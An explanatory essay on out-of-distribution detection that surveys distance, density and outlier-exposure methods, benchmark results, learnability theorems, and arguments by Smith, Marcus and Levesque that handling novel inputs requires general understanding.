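The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each category forms one roughly oval cloud. If the cats form two clouds, one of furry cats and one of hairless ones, their average may lie in the empty space between them, and a strange image that lands there will look familiar. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this assumption. It stores the features of the training images, scales each list of features to length 1, and measures the distance r_k from the new input to its k-th closest stored image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with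 Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) flags the input when

r_k > some threshold

With k = 1, a single odd training image nearby would be enough to make an input look familiar, while a larger k requires several nearby images. The method has to keep the features stored, but approximate search can find neighbours among billions of images in milliseconds.

### Modelling the inputs directly

It seems more direct to estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution and flag the improbable ones. Statisticians have long done this for data with few dimensions by placing a small bump of probability on each training example and adding up the bumps. With n examples x₁ to xₙ, d dimensions, a bump shape K and a bump width h, the estimate is

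p̂(x) = [1 / (n·h^d)] · Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

This method, called kernel density estimation, becomes impractical for images, which have thousands of dimensions. Researchers therefore turned to generative models, which are neural networks that learn a distribution well enough to produce new examples from it.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that the probabilities deep generative models assign to inputs can't reliably identify even the data the models learned from. A model trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 can assign higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images. The paper suggests that the models respond to low-level pixel statistics rather than to what an image depicts.

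The failure can be close to total. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) includes a comparison in which one generative model had an AUROC of 0.091 on this task, meaning that it ranked the house number as more familiar in about nine pairs out of ten. With the roles swapped and house numbers as the training data, the same method reached 0.990.

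Part of the explanation is that the most probable input need not resemble a typical one. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Yet that sequence will occur only about once in 38,000 tries, because there are so many sequences with around 90 heads. Someone who saw 100 heads in a row would reasonably suspect a different coin, even though no other sequence is more probable.

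Some detectors therefore flag inputs whose probability is either unusually high or unusually low. One test of this kind raised the AUROC on house numbers to 0.870. On CIFAR-100, whose everyday objects and animals are much like those in CIFAR-10, the AUROC was only 0.548, barely better than guessing.

### Training on sample outliers

The detectors described so far learn from familiar data only. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a second collection of images that stand for everything unfamiliar. For a classifier, the training program minimises

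average loss on familiar images + λ · average loss on outliers

where λ sets how much the outliers count. The target for an outlier is equal probability for every category, so the shelter's classifier would learn to answer "one third each" to a teapot. The hope is that it will then be just as unsure about strange images that it never practised on.

Liu and colleagues built a version for the energy score. It penalises familiar images whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below a higher limit, which forces a gap between them. They used a huge collection of small web images, excluding those in CIFAR, as outliers. The share of unfamiliar images that the CIFAR-10 detector missed fell from 33% to 3%.

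How well such a result generalizes depends on the outliers used in training. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the perfect solution to the energy version is equivalent to a classifier that separates the familiar data from the training outliers. If the shelter's outliers were all furniture and crockery, fur alone would be enough to tell pets from outliers, and a fox might pass as a pet. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the method works less well when normal data is very diverse or the anomalies are subtle. For example, random photographs helped little in finding small defects in manufactured goods.

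For this reason, Zhang and colleagues don't let training outliers share categories with test outliers. The first version of their benchmark broke this rule in places, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

### Features from large pretrained models

OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, is the standard benchmark for these methods on images. It covers nearly 40 methods and reserves a separate set of unfamiliar images for choosing a detector's settings, so that researchers don't tune detectors on the test images. Its harder tests for ImageNet use two collections of near-OOD images. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories outside ImageNet's usual thousand, and NINCO has 5,879 images that researchers selected by hand. The easier tests include textures and photographs of plants from the nature website iNaturalist.

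Zhang and colleagues found that no method performed best on every collection. All the methods did much worse when the familiar images included blurred or otherwise altered ones that the detector should let through. Novel inputs are also far more common in these tests than in most real uses. In the ImageNet test with SSB-hard, more than half of the images are novel, so a good score there doesn't mean that most of the inputs a detector flags in real use would be novel.

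In May 2026, Barkley and colleagues examined whether the choice of detector matters less with models pretrained on very large collections. They left the models unchanged and used only their features. Their simplest detector computes a single Mahalanobis distance to the average of all the familiar inputs, so it needs no category labels. The table gives its AUROC with three sizes of DINOv3, an image model. The easier comparisons pair small-image collections such as CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. The harder ones use 200 ImageNet categories as the familiar data.

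| DINOv3 model | Six easier comparisons, average | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.977 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.985 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Large | 0.991 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

A larger model helped most on the hard collections, but on SSB-hard even the largest ranked the familiar image as less familiar than the unfamiliar one in about one pair in seven. Barkley and colleagues also built ReSCOPED, a detector that trains a small additional network to learn the local shape of the familiar features. Good features made this network nearly redundant. ReSCOPED's average AUROC on the two hard collections differed from the simple detector's by 0.093 with the smallest DINOv3, but by only 0.005 with the largest.

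Results on text were less uniform. On CLINC150, where the familiar inputs are requests that a digital assistant can handle, the simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.791 with BERT, an older language model, to 0.903 with the four-billion-parameter version of the newer Qwen3. On a test that mixed film reviews with other kinds of text, it fell from 0.965 to 0.951. Barkley and colleagues suggest using a detector to reject unfamiliar requests before the language model begins to answer. ReSCOPED added about 5 milliseconds per request. A detector used this way only computes a score from the model's features, without having the model reason in words about the request.

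"Unfamiliar" in these tests means unlike the data for one particular task. The many images used to pretrain the model probably included most of the test's novel categories. The results are therefore good evidence that large models can separate one task's usual inputs from other categories in their pretraining data, but weaker evidence that they can detect objects missing from that data too. Li and colleagues go further and argue that scores from a classifier's outputs or features measure something other than novelty.

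### Detecting a change over time

A car or a robot receives a stream of inputs, and a warning is useful only if it comes early enough. False alarms also add up quickly. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a program that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Each detector first learned from 30 normal flights. The researchers then ran 20 flights with each of nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors, delayed readings, a stuck engine control and a craft that responded too strongly to its engines. Every fault began at step 166 of a flight that could last 500 steps, which left at most 334 steps to detect it.

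The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, uses several neural networks to predict the craft's next state from its current state and the action taken. Its anomaly score is the gap between the actual next state and the closest prediction. A second detector, which summarises the last few readings by statistics such as their average, slope and range, reached 0.839. A plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.649.

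The ranking changed when the researchers measured delay. The prediction-based detector took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, with any flight in which it never raised one counted as 334 steps. The detector based on recent statistics took 49. Mittag and colleagues attribute the difference to the prediction-based detector's threshold, which they had set at the highest score it produced on a separate set of normal data. Most faulty readings therefore scored above normal ones without crossing the threshold. A lower threshold would bring earlier alarms but also more false ones. Either detector would have to flag about 38% of normal steps to catch 95% of faulty ones.

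Comparing later steps of a flight with earlier ones can also make a detector look better than it is. If its score drifts upwards during every flight, it will rank the later, faulty steps as stranger than the earlier, normal ones even if the fault has no effect on the score. When the researchers treated the later part of fault-free flights as faulty, one detector had an AUROC of 0.81. They therefore compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal flight, and this detector's average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54.

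Some faults remained hard for all eight detectors. Delayed readings are individually normal, since the craft was in that position a moment earlier, and the best AUROC for them was 0.697. When the craft overreacted only to its main engine, the best AUROC was 0.636, and the detector with that score raised no alarms in 20 flights. The fastest detector on that fault triggered after 146 steps on average, but its AUROC was 0.47, so its alarms may have had nothing to do with the fault.

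## Why do detectors miss inputs that are plainly different?

Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it photographs of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two groups. Yet the photographs contain enough information for a small child to tell a dog from a truck.

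Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors measure the wrong thing. A detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A score based on logits or softmax probabilities instead measures how clearly one known label beats the others. A distance between features measures how unusual an input is, but only in terms of the features the network learned for its own task. Both quantities often change when an input is novel, so these detectors can do well on benchmarks. But Li and colleagues argue that a better formula for the score can't remove the remaining errors, because they come from measuring the wrong quantity.

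### Uncertainty about the label

A network can have low confidence in its label for an ordinary input. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its categories, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug, and the network may split its confidence between the labels. Li and colleagues compared such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from categories outside the usual thousand. Confidence-based detectors separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

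A network can also assign high confidence to unfamiliar inputs. ImageNet classifiers were as confident on close-up photographs of striped patterns as on familiar images, and all the confidence-based detectors did about as well as guessing. Across 14 models and three collections of unfamiliar images, detection based on the classifier's largest class probability missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

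In one experiment, they took a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on sentence pairs based on image captions. The detectors missed at least 95% of these pairs, which is no better than accepting 95% of inputs at random. However, a miss does no harm if the model answers correctly, and it may still do so here because the new pairs have the same three possible labels as the training pairs.

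Some researchers try to separate two sources of uncertainty. The desk photograph is ambiguous however much data the network is trained on, while a rare breed of dog may be hard to classify only because the training data contains few examples of it. Researchers commonly estimate the second kind, called epistemic uncertainty, by training several networks, called an ensemble, and measuring how much their predictions differ.

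Li and colleagues object that the networks in an ensemble still disagree only about which known label is right. With more familiar training data, they should disagree less, even about inputs that are just as novel. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a final layer to a trained network to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimating the uncertainty in that layer. Detection got worse as they added familiar training data. This is good evidence about a single layer, which has few ways to fit the data. But large networks trained on cats and dogs might agree on every cat and dog and still disagree about airplanes, because the training data does little to constrain how they classify airplanes. The objection is therefore weaker for ensembles of large networks, though they won't necessarily disagree about a given novel input.

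### Features that the network never learned

Detectors that use distances between features fail for a different reason. Li and colleagues trained a network to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 categories: airplanes, cats and trucks. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so the network never had to learn how cats differ from dogs, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely.

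To find out how much of the error comes from such overlap, they tested an "oracle", a detector that gets information no real detector would have. They used four networks trained on ImageNet and three collections of unfamiliar images: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and plants and animals from iNaturalist. For each network and collection, the oracle was a linear classifier trained on the network's features for both familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested on images it had not seen. Even with this help, it could not fully separate the two groups on the harder collections.

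Li and colleagues go a little too far when they call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, because a non-linear classifier, or one that also used features from earlier layers of the network, might do better. Still, if a classifier trained on the unfamiliar images makes mistakes, a detector that has never seen such images will probably make more.

The second problem is that most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty. Suppose a network has 1,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of 1,000 squared deviations, so familiar images score about 1,000, give or take 45. If a novel image deviates by 5 in one feature and is ordinary in the rest, its score rises by only about 24, which is well within normal variation. If the detector used only ten features, including the one that deviates, familiar images would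 score about 10, give or take 4.5, and an extra 24 would be easy to spot.

Li and colleagues tested this by letting the detector use information about the unfamiliar images to choose its features. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, to familiar and unfamiliar images together, and kept whichever number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the best result. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformer networks, this accounted for nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis detector and the oracle.

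But which directions were useful depended on the kind of novel input. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and iNaturalist. Designers who don't know what kind of novelty to expect therefore can't tell which features to keep.

### Missing familiar features and new strange ones

Thomas Dietterich and Alexander Guyer proposed another explanation in 2022, the familiarity hypothesis. It holds that detectors built on deep networks respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. An airplane gets a low familiarity score at the animal shelter because it has no fur or ears. If the hypothesis is right, the detector should accept a photograph of a cat beside a crocodile, because all the usual cat features are there.

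*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) traces this behaviour to the network's last layer. To compute the logit for "cat", this layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Many of the weights are close to zero, because features that help to recognise other categories are of no use for cats. A strange value in one of those features hardly changes the logit.

Suppose there are two features, with weights of 1 and 0.01 for "cat". A typical cat has feature values (9, 1), which gives a logit of 9 + 0.01 = 9.01. A strange object with values (8.5, 30) has a logit of 8.5 + 0.3 = 8.8. The second feature is 30 times its value for a typical cat, but the logits are nearly the same.

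COSTARR is a score that uses the features both before and after this weighting. It joins the two lists into one, which gives (9, 1, 9, 0.01) for the typical cat and (8.5, 30, 8.5, 0.3) for the strange object. It then measures the cosine of the angle between an input's list and the average list for the predicted category, and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. If the typical cat is also the average, its similarity is 1, while the strange object's is 0.72. The final score is

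COSTARR score = largest logit, rescaled to 0–1 × similarity to the predicted category

Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the difference with one ImageNet category. They compared 40 ordinary images of it with the unfamiliar images that a network most confidently put in the same category. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for the ordinary images and 8.14 for the unfamiliar ones, but the average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369. In wider tests with ImageNet as the familiar data, they report statistically significant improvements over earlier methods for five network designs and several collections of unfamiliar images.

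These results suggest that networks often extract information about a strange input and then discard it in the last step. COSTARR can recover this information because it uses the features before the weights suppress them. It can't help when the features are the same, as they nearly were for cats and dogs in the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. It also compares all features with their averages for familiar inputs, so it can't identify which deviations matter for the next kind of unfamiliar input.

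### Practice outliers and larger models

Designers can get the network to learn more features by showing it sample outliers during training. Li and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 classifier. Detection improved on most collections of new categories but not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the training outliers. The classifier's accuracy on altered images of familiar objects also fell by more than 10%. Training it to give low confidence on a wide range of images had apparently lowered its confidence on blurred or snowy versions of its own categories.

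An extra category for "anything else" has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra category. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, since they resemble cups. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Larger models trained on broader data should have less of this problem, because they learn many features that a narrow task doesn't require. Li and colleagues confirmed that scale helps, but found slow progress on ImageNet-OOD. With a very large version of DINOv2, the oracle's error was still more than 5%, and the best real detector did clearly worse than the oracle. Across 54 models, they also found a sudden improvement on ImageNet-OOD among those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. Their training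 had already included the categories that the test treats as new.

The 2026 scaling study by Barkley and colleagues is more encouraging, because a very simple distance detector did well once the model was large enough. This is fairly consistent with the results of Li and colleagues. A model that learned from a vast range of images is likely to have features for dogs even if its present task involves only cats, so the strongest part of their argument, about features that a classifier has no reason to learn, applies to it much less. Irrelevant features remain a problem, although better features seem to reduce it.

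### Why a high probability can be misleading

Detectors that model the familiar inputs directly, instead of using a classifier, can also miss plainly different ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* found that such models can assign a higher probability density (probability per unit of volume) to images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images they were trained on. This is partly because the two collections have similar average pixel values but the house numbers vary less around them, so they lie nearer the middle of the distribution, where the density is higher.

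The same thing happens with the familiar bell curve when there are many dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose we draw each number independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where 0 stands for medium grey. The density at a point depends only on its distance r from the origin:

density ∝ exp(−r²/2)

The density is highest at r = 0, the image in which every pixel is exactly medium grey. The squared distance r² is the sum of 3,072 squares that each average 1, so a typical image has r ≈ √3,072 ≈ 55, and more than 99.9% of the images lie between 53 and 58. The density at the origin is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high as at a distance of 55, but there is so little volume near the origin that practically no images fall there. A detector that flags only low densities would rate the plain grey image as the most normal.

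An obvious remedy is to flag any image whose distance from the origin is far from 55. Li and colleagues point out that this depends on the choice to measure distance. Someone therefore has to decide which summaries of an image matter. If we measure the average of the 3,072 numbers instead, typical images have an average within a few hundredths of 0, so the grey image looks ordinary. An image in which every number is 1 passes the distance test, because its distance is exactly √3,072, or about 55, but its average is 55 standard deviations too high.

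Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh made a more general argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020). A density depends on how we write the inputs down, even when nothing about them changes. If we replace each input x by z = f(x), where f is reversible and x is a single number, the new density is

p_z(f(x)) = p_x(x) / |f′(x)|

where f′(x) is how much f stretches the scale near x. With many dimensions, the stretching of volume takes the place of f′(x).

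Suppose a photograph's brightness x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so a dark photograph with x = 0.1 and a bright one with x = 0.9 look equally normal. If we store the square of the brightness instead, f(x) = x², the density is divided by f′(x) = 2x. It becomes 1/0.2 = 5 for the dark photograph and 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56 for the bright one. The dark photograph now looks nine times as normal as the bright one, although the photographs are the same and each scale can be converted into the other. A suitable f can make a familiar input look rarer than a strange one, so even a model with perfect densities can't guarantee detection.

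What a detector needs is a comparison. By Bayes' rule, if π is the share of inputs that are novel,

odds that x is novel = [π · p(x | novel)] / [(1 − π) · p(x | familiar)]

A change of scale divides both densities by the same stretching factor, so the odds stay the same. But the formula requires p(x | novel), a description of what novel inputs look like, which designers usually don't have.

Li and colleagues give an example in which a worse model of the familiar data is a better detector. Familiar and novel inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags inputs far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, rates larger numbers as more unusual, and its AUROC is 0.92. It does better only because the novel inputs happen to lie above the familiar ones. If they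 had been centred on −2, its AUROC would have been 0.08.

The same conflict appeared in real image features. Deliberately making a statistical model of ImageNet features less accurate steadily improved its detection of images from ImageNet-OOD. More modern generative models have problems too. A diffusion model, which learns to restore noisy images, often restored close-ups of textures accurately despite being trained only on ImageNet, so its errors could not be used to identify the textures as new.

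How much detail a model should capture depends on what it is meant to detect. A shelter might have equal numbers of cats and dogs, but 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. A model that learns how common each breed is will rate a typical dog as 100 times less probable than a typical cat. The model should take breed into account if the goal is to detect rare breeds, but ignore it if the goal is to detect airplanes.

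### What mathematicians have proved

These failures concern particular methods, but theorists have also studied whether any method could work. A detector gets examples of familiar inputs only. Theorists call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough of these examples, can get as close as we like to the lowest possible error rate for every permitted combination of familiar and novel inputs.

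Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that this is impossible if every combination is permitted, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a blurry photograph of a reddish animal could show either a dog or a fox. If one such photograph in a hundred shows a fox, the detector should let them through, and if 99 in a hundred do, it should flag them. The training data contains only dogs and cats in both cases, so the detector can't learn from it which rule is better. Fang and colleagues also proved a version of the result for AUROC.

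In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved that the problem does not disappear when familiar and novel inputs never overlap, even if the detector can collect any number of examples and is given the share π of later inputs that will be novel. Their result also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable.

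The proof uses inputs that are single numbers between 0 and 1. In one possible world, familiar inputs can fall anywhere in this range. In many others, there is a tiny gap in which familiar inputs never fall, and every novel input is the same point inside that gap. However many examples the detector has seen, the gap could be too small to have shown up. Let q be the chance that the detector accepts a number it has not seen before. If a gap exists, the detector lets the novel input through with probability q, which gives an error rate of about πq. If there is no gap, it wrongly flags familiar inputs with probability 1 − q, which gives an error rate of (1 − π)(1 − q). Raising q makes the first error larger and the second smaller. The best compromise is q = 1 − π, where both equal

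π(1 − π)

If one input in ten is novel, no detector can guarantee an error rate below 9%. Accepting every input without any detector gives 10%.

Garov and Chaudhuri also proved a "no free lunch" theorem, named after a classic result that no learning method is best for every problem. Suppose there are 3,000 kinds of input, of which 2,000 are familiar and 1,000 novel, and any division into familiar and novel is possible. The detector sees 1,000 familiar examples, so it learns about at most 1,000 kinds. The kinds it hasn't seen include at least 1,000 familiar ones and all 1,000 novel ones, and it has no way to tell them apart. If it accepts all the unseen kinds, it misses every novel input. If it flags them all, it rejects at least half of the familiar inputs. Averaged over all the possible divisions, its error rate is at least the smaller of π and (1 − π)/2, where π is the share of later inputs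 that are novel. If a tenth of later inputs are novel, this minimum is 10%, the same error rate as having no detector. A larger training set would help with these 3,000 kinds, but the theorem covers problems in which the number of kinds has no limit, so for any fixed number of examples there is a problem on which the detector does this badly.

### Which assumptions make detection possible

Detection becomes learnable if designers know more about how familiar and novel inputs differ. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's main results, all for cases where familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. The last column shows whether designers can work out in advance how many examples will be enough.

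| Further assumption | Learnable? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Novel inputs are always more than a known distance from familiar ones | Yes | Only if the familiar inputs lie in a region of known, limited size |
| The density of familiar inputs, or of novel ones, changes smoothly, with a known limit on how fast | Yes | Only if the familiar inputs lie in a region of known, limited size |
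| The familiar region is convex: it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points | No, if there are at least two dimensions | No |
| The familiar region is convex, and the familiar inputs have a density, so they can't all crowd onto its edge | Yes | No, if there are at least two dimensions |

If novel inputs are always more than a distance τ from familiar ones, a detector can accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples accumulate. Nearest-neighbour detectors work roughly this way, which explains why they can perform well when the network's features place new categories far from familiar ones.

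But the guarantee can require a vast number of examples. The proof divides the familiar region into small cubes and requires training examples in nearly all the important ones. If the region has size R in n dimensions, there can be up to (2√n · R/τ)ⁿ cubes. When R is ten times τ, the limit is 800 cubes in two dimensions but about 10¹⁸ in ten. Real images might need far fewer examples, because they fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

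Convexity is a poor assumption for raw photographs, since the average of two photographs is a double exposure. It may be more reasonable for well-chosen features.

Fang and colleagues describe another condition, which is that for each familiar distribution, a single detector must be nearly as good as possible against every novel distribution that might accompany it. If there are finitely many familiar distributions and the inputs lie in a bounded region, detection is learnable exactly when this condition holds. They also show that when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, detection with ordinary fully connected networks is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this requirement in principle, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of 32 by 32 pixels, so this helps little in practice. They conclude that no detector will work in every setting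 and that designers need different ones for different purposes.

These theorems concern the worst case, in which novel inputs fall exactly where the detector fails to recognize them. This rarely happens in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data has convenient properties, and that theorists might find better results if they studied average cases or let detectors examine a batch of new inputs at once.

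The theorems rule out a detector that learns everything it needs from familiar examples alone. Some knowledge of which differences matter has to come from elsewhere, but it can be modest. An engineer can supply a single number, the distance τ, and a pretrained network can supply features that separate most new categories from the familiar ones. The shelter could reject any photograph in which a simple program finds no animal's face. This would reject the airplane and the teapot without any understanding of either, but it would accept the fox.

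A generally intelligent system would have much more knowledge of this kind, so it might recognise many more sorts of novelty. But the proofs don't depend on how clever the learner is. A person who had seen only the familiar numbers between 0 and 1, and knew nothing else about where they came from, would be no better at finding the gap.

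## Why do some argue that outliers demand general understanding?

A detector needs some knowledge that its training examples can't supply. Engineers can sometimes provide it, as when they set the distance beyond which an input counts as new. But several philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists doubt that anyone can provide enough of it in advance. They think a machine will need something like the general understanding that people bring to a strange situation. Their argument has four premises:

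1. The situations that a system can meet in an open environment have no end, so no rulebook or training set includes them all.
2. A system that matches learned patterns handles only situations that resemble its data.
3. The situations left over are common enough, or harmful enough, that failing in them makes the system unacceptable.
4. Only general understanding lets a system handle the situations left over.

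If all four premises are true, a system needs general understanding to perform acceptably in an open environment. None of the writers below states the argument in exactly this form, and each emphasizes a different premise.

### Does the long tail have an end?

On 5 October 1960, an American radar station at Thule in Greenland warned of a massive Soviet nuclear attack. The warning was given with 99.9% certainty, according to Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*. The radar had picked up its own signals bouncing off the rising moon, which its designers had not allowed for. The people assessing the warning doubted it because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. They took about 15 to 20 minutes to confirm that it was false, according to *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an essay on computers and nuclear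 launch decisions.

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith used the case to defend the first premise in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). Every computer program works from a model that includes some details of the world and omits the rest. A program that calculates drug doses accounts for a patient's weight but not their taste in music. Some traffic lights detect cars by their metal, so they often miss bicycles. Smith once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction because it moved more slowly than the lights' designers had assumed. A model that left nothing out would be too complicated to use, but a program acts in the whole world, including the parts its model omits.

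At the time, the US Defense Department was spending millions of dollars on program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Smith gives the example of a program that should split a number C into two factors, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, a program proved correct may still answer 1 and 14. If the programmer rules out 1, it may answer −1 and −14. The proof shows only that the program meets the specification, and both come from the same model. Even if engineers had proved the Thule software correct, the moon would still have set off the alarm. Smith makes the same objection to simulation, because a simulated sky contains a moon only if someone thought to include it.

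Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, also accepts this premise, although most of his article is about engineering remedies. Nobody can list everything that must be true for a car engine to start, because the list would have to include even the absence of a potato in the tailpipe. He adds that a complete model would be undesirable anyway, because a more complex model needs more training data to reach the same accuracy.

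Designers can respond by restricting the environment. A warehouse robot behind a fence will meet fewer surprises than a taxi. Smith himself says that models work best where the relevant objects and relationships are well defined, such as in warehouse inventories. But a pipe can still burst inside the fence, so restricting the domain makes surprises rarer without eliminating them. Somebody also has to check that the system is still inside its domain.

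The first premise is therefore hard to deny, but it doesn't favour understanding over other methods. Smith applies it to people as well as computers, because human reasoning also relies on partial models. He would be as uneasy about a person as about a computer deciding on a nuclear launch in a few seconds. He suggests that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons systems down. In Greenland, the delay gave people a chance to use what they knew.

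### Can learned patterns reach beyond the examples?

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, illustrates the second premise with a simple task. A small neural network receives a binary number, such as 0010, 1000 or 1010, and has to output the same number. The training numbers are all even, so they end in 0. The network learns to copy new even numbers, such as 1110, but when it receives the odd number 1111, it outputs 1110. Adding layers, or units in each layer, doesn't fix the error.

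The network fails because of how it learns. The last input is 0 in every example, so it contributes nothing to the answer, and training never adjusts the connections leading from it. The correct last output is also always 0, so the network learns to output 0 there. People see at once that the last digit should follow the same rule as the others.

Marcus argues that more data won't remove this weakness in systems that work by similarity. In 2020 his main example was GPT-2, an early language model. Given a prompt in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it answered that there were seventeen. He concluded that a reliable system must keep an internal model of the situation, update it and reason about it using general knowledge.

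Marcus later applied the argument to cars in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, which discusses a crash where a car's software apparently failed to recognise an overturned double trailer. The engineer Philip Koopman had explained that the system was not trained on pictures of such a trailer, whereas a person would have seen that something big was in the road. Marcus thinks a car should follow an abstract rule, "don't run into big things", that applies to objects in any position, whether or not the car has seen them before.

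The binary number example is weaker evidence than it looks. The training numbers fit the rule "copy the input" and the rule "copy the first three digits and write 0" equally well, so they don't determine which one is right. People prefer the first because they assume that all the digits work alike. An engineer can build in the same assumption by making the network use the same connections for every digit. The network would then copy odd numbers correctly without understanding anything about numbers. Marcus points out that calculators add numbers that nobody has added before. His examples support the need for abstract rules, but a system can have some abstract rules without general understanding.

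The second premise is also hard to test on models trained on very broad data. Later language models routinely answer questions like the one about the frogs, and broad training helped image classifiers against unforeseen attacks, although most of those attacks still succeeded. A defender of the premise can reply that the new training data contains more puzzles of this kind, so the questions are no longer far from it. That may well be right, but if every success counts as proof that the input resembled the data, no result could ever refute the premise. Researchers therefore have to fix a measure of resemblance before the test. Marcus did this with the binary numbers, since anyone can check that 1111 is odd and that the training numbers are even. This is much harder with a model trained on a large part of the internet.

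### How much does the remainder matter?

Engineers often start with the most common cases and improve a system until it handles, say, 99.9% of all cases. Hector Levesque argues against this strategy in *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (excerpted in the magazine *Nautilus*). He accepts that it works for building a stronger bridge or learning to walk, where handling easy cases helps with hard ones, but argues that it can fail badly when the rare cases matter most.

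His example is a collection of a trillion numbers. Nearly all of them are small, but 1,000 of them are around 100 trillion, which brings the average to 100,000. Someone who doesn't know this tries to estimate the average by drawing numbers at random.

| Numbers drawn | Largest so far | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 934 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 1,000 |
| 1 million | 10 billion | about 10,000 |
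| Just over 1 billion | 100 trillion | about 100,000 |

The estimate stays at about 10,000 for a very long time before its last jump. Levesque then supposes that each number is the death toll from one simulated year with a new technology, which would eliminate a problem that kills 36,000 people a year. After a billion simulated years, the technology seems to save about 26,000 lives a year on average, but it would actually cause about 64,000 additional deaths a year.

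This result depends on how fast the harm grows as events get rarer. In each of the last two steps of the table, the new event is a thousand times rarer than the previous one but does ten thousand times as much harm, so it adds ten times as much to the average. If the harm grew only a hundredfold at each of these steps, each new event would add a tenth as much as the previous one. The common cases would then account for most of the average, and the engineering strategy would work well.

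The third premise is therefore an empirical claim, and its truth varies by use. A false nuclear warning is close to Levesque's example, because a single error could kill more people than all the smaller ones together. A single car crash can kill only a limited number of people, so the strategy is more promising for cars, though less so if thousands of cars run the same software and make the same mistake on the same day.

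Wider data collection and simulation also shrink the remainder, though slowly when the tail is long. Simulation helps only with events that somebody has thought of or that the simulator can produce by combining familiar parts. But the remainder only has to become small enough for the purpose. One way to find out whether it has is to look at the accident record of driverless taxis such as Waymo's.

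Marcus was sceptical about this in August 2023, just after California allowed Cruise and Waymo to run driverless taxis around the clock throughout San Francisco. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, he mentions a car that got stuck in concrete within days, and concludes that "there's always something new". That supports the first premise but provides little evidence about the third, because a list of strange incidents doesn't include the number of miles driven or the harm done, and a car stuck in concrete is mostly a nuisance.

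### Does the remainder need understanding?

The fourth premise is the most disputed. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, defended a version of it in the 1980s, when many programs were expert systems, which apply rules programmers took from specialists. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called these programs "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original purpose and usually failed to detect their own limits.

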